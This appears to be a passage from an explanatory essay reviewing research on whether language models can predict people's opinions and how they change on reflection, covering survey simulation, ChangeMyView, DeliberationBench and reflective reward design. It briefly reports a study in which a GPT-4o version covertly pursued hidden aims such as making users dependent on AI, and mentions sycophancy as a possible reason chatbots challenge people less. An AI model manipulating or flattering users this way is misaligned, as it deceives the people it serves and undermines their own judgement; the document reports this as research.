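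Simulation can predict average responses well. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 simulated how samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. This held for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain it. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, much as Gemini did with the voters.

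A model that gives realistic answers may still be wrong about what changes people's answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared three small language models with data from 59,508 people in 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models fitted to human data, but their errors about the effects of the messages were about twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic individual answers usually made the estimates of those effects less accurate. Checking a persona against someone's present views is therefore a poor way to find out whether it can predict their later ones.

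### Which arguments change a view

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they mark it with the Greek letter delta. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that earned a delta and one to the same post that did not. They compared simulating and forecasting directly by having eight models judge each reply separately, once while playing the original poster and once as an outside observer predicting the poster's reaction.

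The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance accuracy is 50% and κ is twice the accuracy minus 1. When the models played the poster, κ ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which was right about 59% of the time.

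All eight models were more likely to predict that an argument had failed when they judged it as an observer rather than as the poster. The change was largest for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. As the poster, it wrongly accepted an argument in 37.6% of all its judgements and wrongly rejected one in 8.0%. As an observer, these figures were 8.6% and 38.2%. Asking for a forecast therefore changed the kind of mistake it made but hardly changed its total error rate.

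Chen and colleagues also found that people were more likely to change their view after replies that introduced material missing from the original post, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to it. This difference is worrying for anyone who wants to predict what people would want on reflection, because people often change their minds when they encounter a consideration they had overlooked.

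The models' scores are weaker evidence of poor ability than they seem. A delta shows that a reply persuaded the poster, but a good reply may earn none because the poster had already changed their mind in another exchange. The models also had no information about the posters beyond what the posters had written. The researchers compared the models' predictions with the posters' own verdicts, not with other people's guesses, so it is unclear whether a human stranger would do much better than 59%.

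In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict changes in individual people's beliefs. They had 1,035 people talk to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Four models then read the conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. GPT-4o's typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone.

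Adding each person's demographics and personality scores made little difference for most of the models. The conversation contains more useful information, including replies that sometimes show the person starting to agree. Part of the correlation may come from the first rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 can't move up much. Many participants talked to a version of GPT-4o with a hidden aim, such as making them more dependent on AI. A model that correctly predicts their new beliefs has predicted the effect of manipulation, which can differ greatly from what they would want on reflection.

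None of these studies gave a current model a voter's first answers and the briefing, then asked it to forecast that voter's answers after deliberation. That experiment would be the most informative one to run next. Researchers should let the model reason and compare its forecast with a persona's answer and a forecast of no change.

### Deliberation as a standard for influence

*DeliberationBench* uses the polls for a different purpose, to judge whether a model influences people in a good way. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about where an opinion should end up may still agree that balanced information and discussion are a fair way to change it. If conversations with a model move people in the same directions as deliberation does, that is some reason to think the influence is benign.

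In one experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of them discussed policies from four earlier polls, and the rest discussed travel as a control. Across 65 proposals, the average changes in opinion after policy conversations correlated positively with the changes in the polls. The travel group showed no such correlation, so it seems to have come from discussing policy rather than simply from using a chatbot.

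However, the conversations with a model left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican essentially unchanged (+0.03 points on a 0 to 10 scale), whereas the gap shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may challenge people less than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

Participants also rated GPT-5 less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, yet all six models changed people's views by similar amounts. How much people liked an answer at the time was again a poor guide to its effect on them.

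A model can move people towards their considered views without predicting those views, perhaps by giving them relevant facts, as a good encyclopedia would. The result is still encouraging in the case of the chatbot that advises the woman with the letter, because it suggests that ordinary conversation can do some of what deliberation does. Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to reproduce the polls' results, because experts choose the briefing material, opinions go out of date, and a model might sometimes inform people better than the poll did.

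### Reflecting before the model learns

A developer can learn from people's answers after helping them reflect, instead of predicting where reflection will lead. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this with GPT-3.5. In the main study, 21 people watched a simulated agent pick apples in orchards that belonged to several agents, and judged whether it was behaving respectfully.

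The system first groups examples of the agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the person a typical one from each group. The person judges each example and explains why. GPT-3.5 then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. The person says whether these matter and can revise their earlier judgements.

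Next, the system looks for the example τ about which it is least certain. If p₁ is the model's probability that the person would call the behaviour respectful and p₀ the probability that they would not, the uncertainty is

U(τ) = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1. The system prompts the person about the most uncertain example and adds their explanation to the dialogue. GPT-3.5 then evaluates new examples on the person's behalf, using the whole dialogue as context. This makes it a personal reward model without changing its weights.

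A second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. In both studies, the researchers compared their system with a version that collected judgements and explanations but left out the reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels from each person. The table gives accuracy on new examples, where guessing would score 50%.

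| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflective dialogue did best for respect, a word that participants understood in very different ways. It needed only four examples from each person for respect, and six in the driving study. In the driving study, where people agreed more, the networks did considerably better once they had 30 labels per person. Reflective dialogue is therefore most useful when people differ and labels are scarce.

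The gain over the version without reflection doesn't show that the system predicted a change of mind. Only seven of the 21 participants in the respect study and one of the nine in the driving study went back to revise their judgements. The dialogue also gave GPT-3.5 more text about each person's reasons, which could have helped even if nobody's view had changed. Blair and colleagues collected the test labels after the dialogue, so there are no earlier labels to compare them with.

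In interviews, several people said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect means, suggesting that some views did develop. This could be useful reflection, or the system may have helped create the preference it was meant to learn. Researchers could test which is happening by having different models suggest the features and checking whether similar people end up with the same definition.

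### Further than a weekend

A weekend of deliberation moves people only slightly towards what they would want if they knew far more. Participants learn what fits into a briefing and a few discussions, and they keep much the same character and habits of thought. In Yudkowsky's terms, most of the changes in their views are at short distance, because the participants themselves accept the new view within days. No poll can take people as far as extrapolated volition would, and people disagree about how to idealise a person.

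Researchers could test a model's predictions over gradually longer periods. They might recruit people who are deciding whether to leave a job and ask them what they intend to do. They would then provide relevant facts about sick pay, savings and other vacancies, and ask again after a week and after a year. The model would predict both later answers from the first one.

Researchers could also train a probe on the model's hidden states to predict who will later change their minds, using only people who gave the same first answer. The probe then couldn't make this prediction just by detecting what people say now.

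Comparing how accurate predictions are after a week and after a year would show how quickly they get worse as people learn more and their lives change. If accuracy declined slowly, there would be some reason to trust predictions slightly beyond the longest interval tested. There would be much less reason to trust a prediction about someone with centuries of extra knowledge, since the errors might grow in ways that a year of data can't reveal.
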